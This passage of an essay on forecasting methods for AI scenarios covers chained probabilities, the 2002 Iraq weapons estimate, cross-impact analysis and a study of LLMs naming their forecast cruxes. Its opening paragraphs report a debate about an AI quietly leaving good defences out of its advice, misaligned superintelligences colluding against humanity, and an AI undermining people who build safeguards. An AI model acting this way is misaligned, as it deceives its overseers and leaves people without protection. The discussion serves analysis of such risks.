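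Davidson thought people might catch an AI doing this. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences, ask human experts for their own 50, and investigate any good idea the AI had left out. Kokotajlo doubted that the employees would agree on what an omission meant. He pointed out that OpenAI already ignores many ideas for making its power more accountable, and nobody treats this as proof of bad intentions. But he conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted the defences built.

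Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, added that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate against humanity and divide what they gained. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't instead make a deal with people and expose the others. Finnveden agreed that people should try to offer such deals, but doubted people would credibly offer enough.

So the ending depends on whether someone independent of the leading AI will have a capable and trustworthy model when the attack comes, which neither side can take for granted. If someone does, the attack may fail or never happen, but otherwise Buterin's filters and secure code may never get built.

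The cyber premise affects how likely such a defender is. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of having one is 20% if a few state-backed companies dominate and 60% if they don't. The chance is then about 43% if the cyber premise is false. It falls to 40% if the premise is true but works only through the original chain, and to 35% if the direct effects are included. Giving the best models to selected defenders could protect hospitals and banks for a few years but make it less likely that anyone could resist a hostile superintelligence later.

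Kokotajlo invited Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, with a clear branching point, and predicted that Buterin would struggle with the dates. For example, Buterin's protective tools might not be possible until 2028, when OpenBrain's AI could already be undermining the people building them.

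## Why authors overlook the premises that matter most, and how to find them

The cyber premise is easy to test once someone has written it down. Authors leave many other premises unwritten because they have stopped thinking of them as guesses. An author might give a company merger a 70% chance in chapter two, write chapter three assuming it goes ahead, and treat the merged company as a fact by chapter six.

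### How a guess comes to be treated as settled

Psychologists and US Army researchers studied this habit in the 1970s. They used the term "multistage inference" for reasoning in which each uncertain conclusion becomes the starting point for the next. For example, an analyst might infer from a scout's report that there are tanks at a bridge, and from the tanks that the enemy plans to attack. *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) examines a shortcut in which people carry only the answer they think most likely into the next step. Someone using it would decide that the tanks are probably there, then reason much as if they certainly were.

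Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, adds that people may adjust their final estimate to allow for the doubt they left out. He tested 22 enlisted men who had just trained as image interpreters. Each problem gave them two hypotheses and reports from a source whose reliability they knew. They chose the hypothesis they thought more likely and stated the odds in its favour, and Johnson compared their odds with the correct ones.

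The men generally drew weaker conclusions than the evidence supported. But as the source became less reliable, their odds rose relative to the correct odds, and at the lowest reliability they were generally too confident. They seemed to judge each report as if it were true and then scale the result down by the source's reliability.

The scout's report shows why this goes wrong. Suppose an attack has even odds beforehand, and tanks would be at the bridge in 90% of cases if the enemy plans to attack and 10% if not. The scout is right 70% of the time, and he reports tanks. If his report were certain, the odds of an attack would be 9 to 1. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 6.3 to 1, or 86%. But the scout could also be wrong, so the correct calculation has two parts:

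P(report given attack) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

P(report given no attack) = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34

The correct odds of an attack are therefore less than 2 to 1, a 66% chance. If the scout were right only half the time, his report would provide no information, but multiplying would still give odds of 4.5 to 1.

Doubt about the source also weakens strong evidence more than weak evidence. If tanks were at the bridge in 60% of cases before an attack and 40% otherwise, the scout's unreliability would cut the odds from 1.5 to about 1.2, a much smaller fall than from 9 to 1.9. According to Johnson, earlier experimenters had found that this wasn't obvious to people. People may therefore overrate an unreliable source most where the evidence in a chain is most impressive.

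Authors can make the same mistake with events. Suppose an author gives the first event a 70% chance, and each later one 70% if the event before it happens and 10% if it doesn't. If she treats each event as settled before moving to the next, she will give the third event a 70% chance too, although her own estimates imply 41%. Johnson's volunteers knew how reliable their sources were, but a scenario's author has to guess this as well.

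### What is easy to picture

Kahneman and Tversky (1981) suggested in *The Simulation Heuristic* that people often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine a story that leads to it. An author who has spent months imagining one route to superintelligence will find that route very easy to imagine, and may therefore overestimate its likelihood.

A scenario seems good when no step between today and the outcome feels surprising. Kahneman and Tversky observed informally that how plausible a scenario seems depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links. A scenario with thirty fairly safe steps can therefore feel as likely as one with three, even though it is far more likely to go wrong somewhere.

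They also expected people to favour dramatic turning points over slow changes, and outcomes with one plausible route over outcomes with many unlikely ones. They offered these as hypotheses because there was little research at the time. In their later experiment, professional forecasters rated a break in relations between the superpowers as more likely when the scenario also included an invasion of Poland, which fits the general idea.

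Authors may overlook premises that don't appear as events. The theft of a model's weights makes a memorable chapter in *AI 2027*. The premise that one company stays several months ahead of its American rivals has no chapter of its own, though much of the plot depends on it. A premise can also fail in many dull ways, and people may think it safe because each one is unlikely by itself.

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

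In October 2002, while Congress was debating whether to authorise a war, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that they had produced in less than three weeks. To save time, the officers in charge began with passages from earlier papers. They also skipped the usual review by outside experts, who a senior official later said would only have been an "amen chorus".

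The US Senate's intelligence committee spent a year comparing the estimate with the reports underneath it, and published its findings in 2004. Its clearest example concerned chemical weapons and had three steps:

1. Analysts saw a particular type of tanker truck, which they considered a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.
2. Largely because of the truck, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons between sites in the spring of 2002.
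3. Largely because of those suspected movements, they judged that Iraq had started making chemical weapons again and had as much as 500 tonnes of chemical agent, much of it added in the past year.

The committee called this "layering", by which it meant building an assessment mainly on previous judgements, without substantial new intelligence. It accepted that analysts often need to do this, but complained that they hadn't carried the doubts forward. A reader of the third judgement couldn't tell that it rested on the second, or that the second rested on evidence about a truck. If each step had the 70% and 10% chances of the example above, readers would have seen a 70% judgement where the evidence supported 41%.

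The judgement on biological weapons had fewer layers but was just as fragile. The agencies concluded that every key part of Iraq's programme was active and that most parts were larger than before the 1991 Gulf War. They relied mainly on an assessment that Iraq had mobile laboratories. Most of the reporting on the laboratories came from one man whom American intelligence officers had no direct access to.

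Readers could forget a doubt even when the author had written it down. The *Key Judgments* of the CIA's public paper from the same month reported that most specialists thought Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, while some thought they were for conventional weapons. The next point calculated how many nuclear weapons a year Iraq could make with centrifuges built from such tubes. The calculation is conditional, so it isn't wrong, but a reader is likely to remember it without the disagreement about the tubes.

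All these judgements depended on the same premise, that Iraq still had active weapons programmes. It was a reasonable guess, since Iraq had hidden such programmes before 1991 and lied about them. But it also influenced how analysts read new evidence. The agencies told their collectors to find out where the weapons were and how many there were, but not whether there were any. They tended to assume that sources who denied the weapons existed were lying or ignorant. When UN inspectors visited a suspected biological weapons site in late 2002 and found no such work there, analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception.

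Analysts also treated Iraq's use of front companies as a sign that its purchases were for weapons. Yet Iraq often used front companies to buy legitimate goods, partly because this was quicker than going through the UN. The analysts should have asked how likely Iraq would have been to use front companies if it had no weapons programme. If it was about as likely to use them either way, their use was almost no evidence of a programme.

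The committee judged whether the evidence supported the estimate, not whether the estimate was true. It found the judgements about Iraq's missiles reasonable. Inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons after the invasion, but the layering would have been a mistake even if they had.

### Writing out the steps

Army researchers had proposed a remedy for layering almost thirty years earlier. *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis* (Johnson and Halpin, 1974) suggested that analysts write out every step between the evidence and the conclusion, with a probability for each link. An analyst would judge only what a report implied about the next step, and a computer would combine the probabilities to work out what the report implied about the enemy's plans.

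Johnson and Halpin tried this with more than twenty intelligence officers, including those in a pilot study. The officers read 50 messages about an enemy unit near a border and estimated whether it would attack, defend or withdraw. Those who used the system tended to give a higher probability to what the enemy actually did, and to identify it sooner. But the researchers had supplied the probabilities for the intermediate steps themselves, which may have helped. Most of the officers expected the system to save time but not to make them more accurate.

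Johnson and Halpin warn that nobody can be surer of a conclusion than of the weakest step leading to it. This holds when those steps are the only reason to believe the conclusion. They also admit that dividing a problem into steps takes a lot of time and that no formal procedure finds the right steps, so an analyst can include only the premises she has noticed.

### The key assumptions check

Several methods are meant to help authors notice overlooked premises. In one, the key assumptions check, a group starts from its main conclusion and lists everything that must be true for it to hold, including things that seem too obvious to mention. For each premise, the members ask why they believe it, when someone last checked it, and what could make it false. They then sort the premises into well-supported, doubtful and unsupported, and look for evidence about the last two groups.

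For the Iraq estimate, the first item would have been that Iraq had active weapons programmes. It would have been awkward to ask when someone had last checked this, because most of what analysts knew dated from before 1991, and UN inspectors had left in 1998.

The CIA already taught its new analysts to question key assumptions. The Senate committee thought the first lesson analysts neglected was apparently to watch for their own biases. It found no sign that anyone had used the agencies' formal methods for challenging a shared view, such as appointing a devil's advocate. The case is therefore good evidence that people skip such checks when everyone agrees, which is when they need them most, but it doesn't show how well the checks work when people use them.

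### Assumption-based planning

Dewar's method for the US Army begins with a similar list and picks out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. For each one, the planner chooses signposts, which are events that would show that the assumption is failing. She also looks for shaping actions, which make the failure less likely, and hedging actions, which limit the harm if the assumption fails anyway.

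Scenario authors usually can't shape or hedge anything, but they can write down signposts. Suppose the agencies had agreed in October 2002 that finding no weapons work at three named sites would count against their premise. They might still have explained away the inspectors' results, but only in front of colleagues who remembered the agreement.

### Imagining that the forecast has failed

In another method, which the psychologist Gary Klein calls a premortem, the group imagines that some years have passed and the forecast has turned out badly wrong. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why, and then they take turns reading out their reasons. People can criticise the forecast without being disloyal, because the exercise starts by assuming that it failed.

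This makes people who have pictured only success picture routes to failure, and the simulation heuristic gives some reason to expect that to help. But Kahneman and Tversky's own experiments suggest which reasons for failure people will miss. They gave about 120 students a story about Mr Jones, who is killed when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. The students then completed a sentence as his family might, starting from "If only...".

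In one version, Mr Jones left work at the usual time but took an unusual route, and 33 students changed the route while two changed the time. In the other, he left early and took his usual route, and eight changed the route while 16 changed the time. People mostly undid the accident by removing whatever was unusual. They also tended to change the actions of the person they had in mind. When Kahneman and Tversky added details about the teenager, 68% of those answering for his relatives kept the teenager off the road, compared with 28% of those answering for Mr Jones's relatives.

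No student wrote that Mr Jones would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds sooner. When people imagine how an event could have gone differently, they don't seem to replace one ordinary number with another. OpenBrain's lead in *AI 2027* is that kind of number. In a premortem, its authors might imagine a different chief executive or a whistleblower who keeps quiet, but never wonder what would happen if the rivals were one month behind. To catch such premises, someone could underline every quantity in the scenario before the group begins.

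### Changing one premise at a time

An author can also take each premise on her list, suppose it is false, and reread the scenario from that point to see which events still make sense. Rereading once for each premise is tedious, but the method doesn't depend on anyone thinking of a dramatic failure.

She will miss premises that matter only in combination, such as the two votes on OpenBrain's committee. Testing every pair would take another 66 rereadings, so it is more realistic to test only pairs that affect the same decision.

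It is also unclear what else should change along with the premise. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of imagining the consequences of a civil war in Saudi Arabia. Someone could add the war to the country as it is now, or first imagine a country in which such a war would be unsurprising. That country might already have an unpopular government and a divided army, so the war there could go very differently. An author should at least write down which version she means.

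### Conditional trees, and the cyber premise

These methods can produce a long list of doubtful premises, and an author needs to know which to investigate first. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, uses conditional trees for this. Its researchers ask experts which early events would most change their estimate of a later outcome. The researchers turn those events into questions with dates and clear answers, and forecasters estimate the outcome's probability under each answer. The researchers add the most informative questions to the tree, and the forecasters can then ask, for each answer, what they would most want to know next.

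One simple way to measure how informative a question is uses the average amount by which its answer would change the forecast. If the chance of a "yes" is p, then

average change = 2 × p × (1 − p) × link strength

with the link strength taken as positive. This combines Dewar's two tests. The link strength measures how much depends on the premise, and p × (1 − p) measures how uncertain it is. An earthquake would ruin the house-hunting couple's plan, but at odds of one in a thousand the question changes their forecast by about a tenth of a percentage point on average. If there is a 15% chance that the bank will refuse them, and a refusal would cut their chance of getting the house and the school by 50 points, that question is worth about 13 points.

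The same calculation applies to the scenario in which state-backed companies come to dominate the AI industry. The table uses the earlier illustrative figures, including the direct effects, and gives the cyber premise a 50% chance of being true, so the chance of dominance starts at about 53%. The premise is too vague to be a question in a tree, so the first row replaces it with a test that someone could run. Suppose a "yes" would lower the chance that the premise is true to 20%, and a "no" would raise it to 80%.

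| Question | Chance of "yes" | Dominance if "yes" | Dominance if "no" | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an ordinary model with a good scanner find nearly as many unknown flaws as the best model? | 50% | 47% | 59% | 6 points |
| Does the government limit open-weight models? | 45% | 69% | 40% | 14 points |
| Does someone steal a leading model? | 40% | 49% | 55% | 3 points |

An author who cares mainly about dominance would learn most from the second question. The first is still worth asking because a company could run the test in a few weeks, while the policy might take years to settle. The first question also matters much more to the start of the story, since its answer would change the chance of early access by about 16 percentage points on average.

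The third row is low for a less obvious reason. A theft by itself makes dominance ten points less likely. But thefts are more likely if the cyber premise is true, so news of a theft also makes that premise more believable, which offsets nearly half of that drop.

All these figures are guesses, and different guesses could reorder the rows. The author would still have learned that the question she started with may not be the one that affects her ending most.

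### Can language models name their own cruxes?

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests roughly whether an AI model can identify the premises its own forecast depends on. The paper defines a crux as a question on which a model's separate forecasts of the same event disagree, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

They had a small OpenAI model forecast the winner of 59 college basketball games, nine times each, from prepared scouting reports. Another small model made about 30 forecasts for each of 15 events on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. They then collected cruxes in three ways. They asked a model to predict the cruxes before seeing any forecast, to pick them out of a single forecast, and to compare the forecasts two at a time and note the facts on which they differed.

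Reber and colleagues used the third list as the standard. To compare each of the other lists with it, they grouped questions that the same evidence would settle and counted the groups containing questions from both lists. They also shuffled the questions between the two lists at random to see how much overlap to expect by chance.

| How they got the cruxes | Overlap in basketball (by chance) | Overlap on Metaculus (by chance) |
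|---|---|---|
| Predicted in advance | 13% (39%) | 40% (71%) |
| From a single forecast | 19% (25%) | 49% (44%) |

The predicted cruxes overlapped with the real ones much less than a random shuffle would. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts disagreed about details such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific questions, the gap shrank by about a third. They found a gap in the same direction with three open-weight models.

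On Metaculus, the model predicting the cruxes had only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches, so the model may have lacked evidence that the forecasts used. The basketball test is fairer because the model had all the same reports. But the study counts every disagreement equally, so it doesn't show whether the model missed the cruxes that would have changed the forecast most.

A separate test, CruxBench, comes closer to that question because it scores each crux by how far its answer moves a prediction market. According to Reber and colleagues, the best model scored 0.016 bits, and a baseline that picked moments at random scored 0.007. Both scores are tiny, since settling a question with even odds yields one bit.

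Several scenario authors could use the third method themselves by writing forecasts separately and then comparing them in pairs to see which facts they disagree about. More forecasts would probably turn up more cruxes. In the basketball study, two forecasts gave about four distinct cruxes and nine gave 28, with no sign that the number was levelling off.

But comparing forecasts can't reveal a premise that every forecaster shares. In 2002 it would have exposed the agencies' dispute about the aluminium tubes, which had been going on since the spring of 2001, but probably not the premise that Iraq had active weapons programmes, because hardly anyone disagreed with it.

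### Testing a policy by writing a scenario

Writing a scenario can itself reveal premises. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they improve the world. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each company and government has already done everything that serves its interests.

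For example, many people propose that the United States beat China to human-level AI. The group quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what America would do next if China responded by racing to build its own within a year. America could sabotage the Chinese projects, sell China the technology or simply enjoy the economic growth, and each choice leads to a different scenario. The proposal depends on an unstated premise about which one America would choose.

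Retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI is another example. Retraining worked in the past because machines created jobs that machines couldn't do. An author who writes the story out has to say which jobs are left when AI can do all office work, and how long it will take AI researchers to build robots for those jobs. The group found a gap in its own plans the same way when it noticed that a treaty in its next scenario needed verification technology that didn't exist yet.

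One reader objected that leaders such as President Trump often don't follow their country's interests, so a story in which everyone acts sensibly could be badly wrong. In a note, the group partly allows for this by accepting that people may fail to act in their own interests, but it asks the author to give the reason. Giving the reason at least makes the premise about that person's character explicit.

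The group treats a plausible story as a minimum requirement, much as a builder has to submit a blueprint before getting a contract. For a small policy, it suggests finding a story in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how likely that story is and how much the author had to contrive the plot to make the policy matter. It also recommends asking "what if?" questions, such as "What if the head of the company secretly wanted to be a dictator?"

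The AI Futures Project admits that writing a scenario can make its author too confident, and cites the simulation heuristic as a reason. It also admits that readers can't easily tell which details the rest of a scenario depends on, so critics can spend their time on trivial ones. Readers also can't see how confident the author is in each event, since it would be awkward to write that the government nationalises the AI companies "with 38% probability". The group suggests footnotes and supplements, as in *AI 2027*. An author who has used any of the methods above could also print her list of premises beside the story, with the probability of each one and the events that depend on it.

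## How a changed detail should change the rest of the chain

When an event turns out differently from the forecast, the forecaster should reconsider what led to it as well as what follows from it. Suppose a couple selling their flat get an offer at the full price on the first day. They can bring forward the house purchase and the move. But the quick sale is also evidence that prices in the town were already rising, in which case the house will cost more than they planned. They would miss this if they changed only the later dates. If the buyer had been an aunt who wanted to help, the quick sale would not have been evidence of rising prices.

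Even a detail can be evidence about what came before it. The United States limited chip exports to China well before the date in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. If nothing later in his story had depended on that date, the early limits would still have been evidence that American officials were more worried about China than he had assumed.

Tversky and Kahneman (1977) argued in *Causal Schemata in Judgments Under Uncertainty* that thinking in causes and effects can bias how people weigh evidence. Scenario authors are probably especially prone to this bias, because they have spent months arranging events from cause to effect and have little practice reasoning from effect back to cause.

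### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes between seeing an event happen and making it happen. Someone who sees an event can reason back to its likely causes. But if an outside decision forces the event, its usual causes play no part, so the event is no evidence about them. The event's effects follow in both cases. Pearl marks the forced case with the word "do", writing P(D given do(A)) instead of P(D given A).

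In the cyber chain, developers give selected defenders early access and withhold general release (A) with a probability of 85% if cyber defence needs the models that are best at attack (D), and 30% if it doesn't. Suppose an author gives D even odds and then sees developers restrict a model:

P(D and A) = 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425

P(A) = 0.425 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.575

P(D given A) = 0.425 / 0.575 = 0.74

The restriction raises her probability for the premise from 50% to 74%. Suppose the developers had planned to sell the model to everyone, but a court stopped the general release because of a patent dispute and left the contracts with selected defenders in place. The dispute has nothing to do with cyber defence, so D stays at 50%.

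The next event in the chain, a standing say for the government, has a 70% chance in both cases because it depends only on whether the restriction happens. An author who checked only that event would miss the differences in events that depend on the premise by another route, such as limits on open-weight models. The last row of the table includes the premise's direct effects on dominance.

| | Before the news | Developers choose to restrict | A court forces the restriction |
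|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber premise is true | 50% | 74% | 50% |
| Government gains a say | 53% | 70% | 70% |
| Limits on open-weight models | 45% | 57% | 45% |
| A few companies dominate | 53% | 61% | 58% |

How far the author should raise D depends on what else could have led to the restriction. Developers might hold back a dangerous model regardless of what defenders need. If a restriction were 70% likely even when the premise was false, seeing one would raise D only to 55%.

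Real events rarely fit either case exactly. Anthropic itself decided to hold back Mythos Preview, so an author can reason back from that decision. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request, which looks more like an outside decision. But officials were already worried about what such models could do, so their request probably shared some causes with Anthropic's decision. The request also gave the government an immediate say, so the author could no longer use the 70%.

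### Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence

Often an author can't be sure that an event has happened. Suppose a newspaper reports, from unnamed sources, that developers will restrict their next models, and she raises her probability of a restriction from 57.5% to 80%. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for passing such a change on to other beliefs. The author works out what she would believe if the restriction were certain, and what she would believe if it were certain not to happen. She then averages the two, using her new probabilities as weights:

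new P(D) = P(D given A) × new P(A) + P(D given not A) × new P(not A)

P(D given not A) is 0.075 / 0.425, or about 0.18. Her new probability for the premise is therefore 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 63%. The same method raises the chance that the government gains a say from 53% to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%.

For the scout's report of tanks at the bridge, the rule gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%, the same answer as the longer calculation.

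Jeffrey's rule gives the right answer only if the news changes the probability of the premise solely by changing the probability of the event. If the newspaper also reports that cheaper models had missed dozens of flaws in the developers' own tests, that is direct evidence about the premise, and the author can no longer use the 74% and the 18%.

The order in which news arrives can also change the result. Suppose that after reading the article, the author sees new tests of small models and lowers D to 40%. By Jeffrey's rule, the chance of a restriction then falls from 80% to 71%. If she had seen the tests first and chosen the same two figures, she would have ended with D at 55% and the restriction at 80%. The results differ because each step fixes a final figure, which partly overrides the step before it. She can make the order irrelevant by recording how strong each piece of evidence is instead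 of a final figure. For example, if she judged the article three times as likely to appear when a restriction is coming as when it isn't, she would multiply the odds of a restriction by three.

### Cross-impact analysis

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in 1966 to work out how the forecasts in a large set affect one another. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, recalls that they first used it in a game called Future, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away to mark its 100th anniversary. Each card described a possible event and gave its probability. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the chances of other events.

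The version for researchers uses a table instead of the cards. Experts estimate the probability of each event, then estimate what that probability would become if each of the other events happened, taken one at a time. Gordon illustrates the method with five events in the chemical industry, but three are enough to show how it works.

| If this event happens | Its own initial chance | Chance of more government intervention | Chance of research by computer | Chance of declining returns |
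|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government intervenes more in innovation | 20% | – | 35% | 40% |
| Computers do much of chemical research | 25% | 20% | – | 5% |
| Returns on conventional research decline | 20% | 15% | 50% | – |

A computer then plays the game many times. Each time, it takes the events in random order, decides each one by chance and revises the odds of the others. The odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Declining returns start with a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25. Government intervention alone raises the chance to 40%, or odds of 0.67, so it multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Research by computer alone lowers the chance from 20% to 5%, which multiplies the odds by about 0.21. If both happen, the odds become 0.25 × 2.7 × 0.21, or about 0.14, which is a 12% chance.

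The researcher can change one entry, run the program again and see which events become more or less likely. Gordon suggests spending more effort on the entries that make a large difference.

Taking the events in random order causes a problem that Gordon doesn't mention. When he makes research by computer certain, the chance of declining returns falls from 20% to 13%, although the entry in the table is 5%. The result is about halfway between 20% and 5%, probably because in half of its runs the program decides whether returns decline before it reaches the research. Panula-Ontto (2016), in *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis*, considers poor treatment of time a significant drawback of the most widely used techniques. The AXIOM method gives every statement a position in time.

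The best-known objection to cross-impact analysis is that experts often enter inconsistent probabilities. If one event has a 50% chance and another has a 60% chance, both must happen in at least 10 and at most 50 out of 100 futures, so the chance of the first event given the second must be between 17% (10 out of 60) and 83% (50 out of 60). Gordon has the experts check each entry against limits like these.

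The chemical example shows that this check isn't enough. If declining returns raise the chance of research by computer to 50%, the two happen together in 0.20 × 0.50 = 10% of futures. If research by computer lowers the chance of declining returns to 5%, they happen together in 0.25 × 0.05 = 1.25%. Both entries are within Gordon's limits, but they can't both be correct conditional probabilities.

Yet both entries make sense as causal effects. Declining returns could push companies towards computers, and computers could then improve the returns. The effects of making an event happen (doing) can point in opposite directions, but the effects of learning that it happened (seeing) can't, because if news of one event makes another more likely, news of the second must make the first more likely too. The question put to the experts doesn't make clear which kind of effect they should estimate, so some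 of their apparent mistakes may come from the wording.

Moskowitz and Sarin (1983), in *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, report that people in several controlled settings often broke the rules of probability when they estimated conditional probabilities. A joint probability table significantly reduced the number of inconsistent answers. For two events, the table has four boxes: both events, only the first, only the second, and neither. Someone filling it in for the chemical industry would have to choose between 10% and 1.25% for the single box that covers both events.

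Salo, Tosoni and colleagues point out in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* that when there are many events, the experts' statements may not fit any set of probabilities, and it can be hard to tell which statement is wrong. They propose checking each new statement against the earlier ones and accepting ranges as well as exact figures. A computer then finds the highest and lowest risk that fit all the statements. Michel Godet's SMIC method instead uses a computer to change the inconsistent entries as little as possible. But Panula-Ontto notes that more than one set of changes can work, and the choice between them is partly arbitrary.

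It is also unclear whether cross-impact analysis makes forecasts more accurate. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other industries, found theoretical arguments that it does but no empirical studies. Gordon thought one of the main benefits was what experts learn while filling in the table. For example, they might discover that their original estimate had ignored another event.

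### Forecasts that change their own conditions

A published forecast can affect the events it is about. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. Suppose policymakers order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast of 80% then leads to distancing and few cases, while a forecast of 20% leads to no distancing and many cases, so any number the forecaster publishes will be wrong.

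She can solve this by making two conditional forecasts, one of many cases without a distancing order and one of few cases with it. Policymakers read both and order distancing, and there are few cases, as she forecast. But this works only if her forecasts affect the number of cases solely through the policymakers' decision. If the forecasts frighten people into staying home, there may be few cases even without an order.

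Another difficulty is that nobody sees what would have happened under the policy the government rejected. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual ways of scoring forecasts don't generally reward honesty in this situation. Suppose one policy would succeed half the time and another a tenth of the time. If the forecaster says so, the government chooses the first, whose result is hard to predict. If she claims that the first policy would never work, the government chooses the second, whose failure is easy to predict. Lying gets her a better score on average, and nobody finds out because the first policy is never tried.

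Scenario authors face a related problem when a forecast event doesn't happen. Suppose an author forecasts that spies will steal a leading model. The company reads her scenario and guards the model better, and no theft occurs. She shouldn't conclude that the spies never wanted the model, because her warning may have stopped them.

### A procedure for revising a scenario

An author can use these ideas in eight steps:

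1. Name what changed. "Developers sold the model to everyone, with filters" is more useful than "early access didn't happen".
2. Ask why it changed. The usual causes may have been at work, or an outside decision may have forced the change, perhaps because someone read the scenario.
3. Revise the premises above the event, unless its usual causes had nothing to do with the change.
4. List everything that depends on the event or on a revised premise.
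5. Revise those forecasts in time order.
6. Keep any outcome that has another route, and write down what that route is.
7. Stop when the changes are smaller than the forecast's own uncertainty.
8. Record the reason for each change.

The time order in step 5 saves a lot of work. Cross-impact balances, a version of cross-impact analysis without probabilities, has no such order. Experts rate how strongly each factor in a scenario favours each possible state of the others, usually from −3 to 3. A scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state that the others favour most. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) gives an example in which people influence one another's opinions. Correcting the opinions that don't fit often makes other people's opinions inconsistent, so it can take several rounds to reach a consistent scenario.

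*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) explains that repeated updating settles on either a fixed scenario or a small cycle, which repeats without end. Salo and colleagues cite an example in which only three of 324 combinations were consistent, and construct a table with no consistent combinations. In a dated scenario, each event depends only on earlier ones, so the author can work back to the premises once and then forward through the later events once.

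For step 7, she needs a rough idea of how uncertain her estimates are. She could make the same estimate again a week later without looking at her first answer, or ask a co-author to make it. If the two estimates differ by five points, a change of one or two points isn't worth passing on. In the original cyber chain, a ten-point change in the chance of early access changes the chance that the government has a say by four points and the chance of dominance by 1.2 points, so she could stop after updating the chance that the government has a say.

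The stopping rule has exceptions. Ten one-point changes in the same direction are worth passing on together. A small change also matters if it could push something past a threshold, such as a majority on OpenBrain's committee.

Recording the reason for each revision makes it easier to undo. If the newspaper withdraws its report about the developers, the author can reverse the changes she based on it and keep the others.

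### When the ending survives for a different reason

Suppose a company runs a careful test and learns that an ordinary model with a good scanner finds nearly all the flaws that the best model does. The author decides that the cyber premise is false. Her scenario ended with a few state-backed companies dominating the industry, and she wants to know whether that ending still makes sense.

The forecaster first identifies the part of the premise that failed, which was the claim that the strongest models find flaws that weaker ones miss. Her forecasts about attackers rest on the same claim, so they have to change too. If ordinary models find nearly every flaw, criminals can use them to find those flaws as well. Hospitals may therefore be in more danger until they install their patches, even though they no longer need the best model.

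Working forward, she lowers the chances of early access, the government having a say, and limits on open-weight models to what they would be if the premise were false. This reduces the chance of dominance from 53% to 43%. If her estimate for dominance is uncertain by about ten points, the stopping rule suggests that she can leave the ending unchanged.

But the story no longer explains the ending well. With the premise false, dominance happens in 42.6% of futures, but the full chain, in which early access and a government say come with dominance, happens in only 12.6%. About 70% of the futures that end in dominance therefore get there without following the whole chain. Under step 6, she has to name another route, such as the cost of chips.

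The new route affects what happens next. Suppose there is an even chance that the next president abolishes the officials' list of approved companies. If the list is abolished, the companies lose their dominance in 60% of cases if they owe it to the list, but in only 10% if they owe it to their chips. Once established, their dominance therefore has a 70% chance of lasting in the first case and 95% in the second.

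For simplicity, suppose that they owe their dominance to the list if the premise is true, and to the chips if it is false. The chance that they come to dominate and stay dominant is then 0.627 × 0.70 = 44% if the premise is true, and 0.426 × 0.95 = 40% if it is false. The premise changes this chance by less than four points, even though it changes the chance that they come to dominate by 20. An author who still credited the list when the premise was false would multiply 0.426 by 0.70 and get 30%, which is ten points too low. She should therefore check that her reason for the ending still holds before she applies the stopping rule.

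### The cost of revising everything

One objection to full revision is that it takes too much work. Gordon says a cross-impact table needs 90 conditional estimates for ten events and 1,560 for 40, and warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". *Risk assessment at AGI companies* also calls the method very complicated and time-consuming, but encourages companies to use it before particularly important decisions, such as releasing a new AI model.

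An author revising a scenario can skip most pairs of events because they have no direct link. If each of 40 events depends directly on two others, there are about 80 links, and a single change usually affects only some of them. The effects also tend to weaken with each link, so the author can often stop after a few.

The author of a scenario usually doesn't need separate estimates for combinations of three or more events. Moskowitz and Sarin argue that estimates for single events and pairs largely determine the rest. But if three events each have even odds and every pair is independent, the chance that all three happen can still be anything from zero to 25%. The author should therefore estimate larger combinations separately when an outcome depends on several events at once, as a close vote does.

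The objection is stronger when nearly every event is closely linked to the one before it, as in *AI 2027*. Rewriting that story around a superhuman coder arriving two years late would take much longer than changing the figures. The author could first publish the new figures and the reasons for them, and leave the old story online with its original date. If few of the old events are still likely, she would probably do better to write a new scenario that starts from the present.

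## What authors have done when a premise failed

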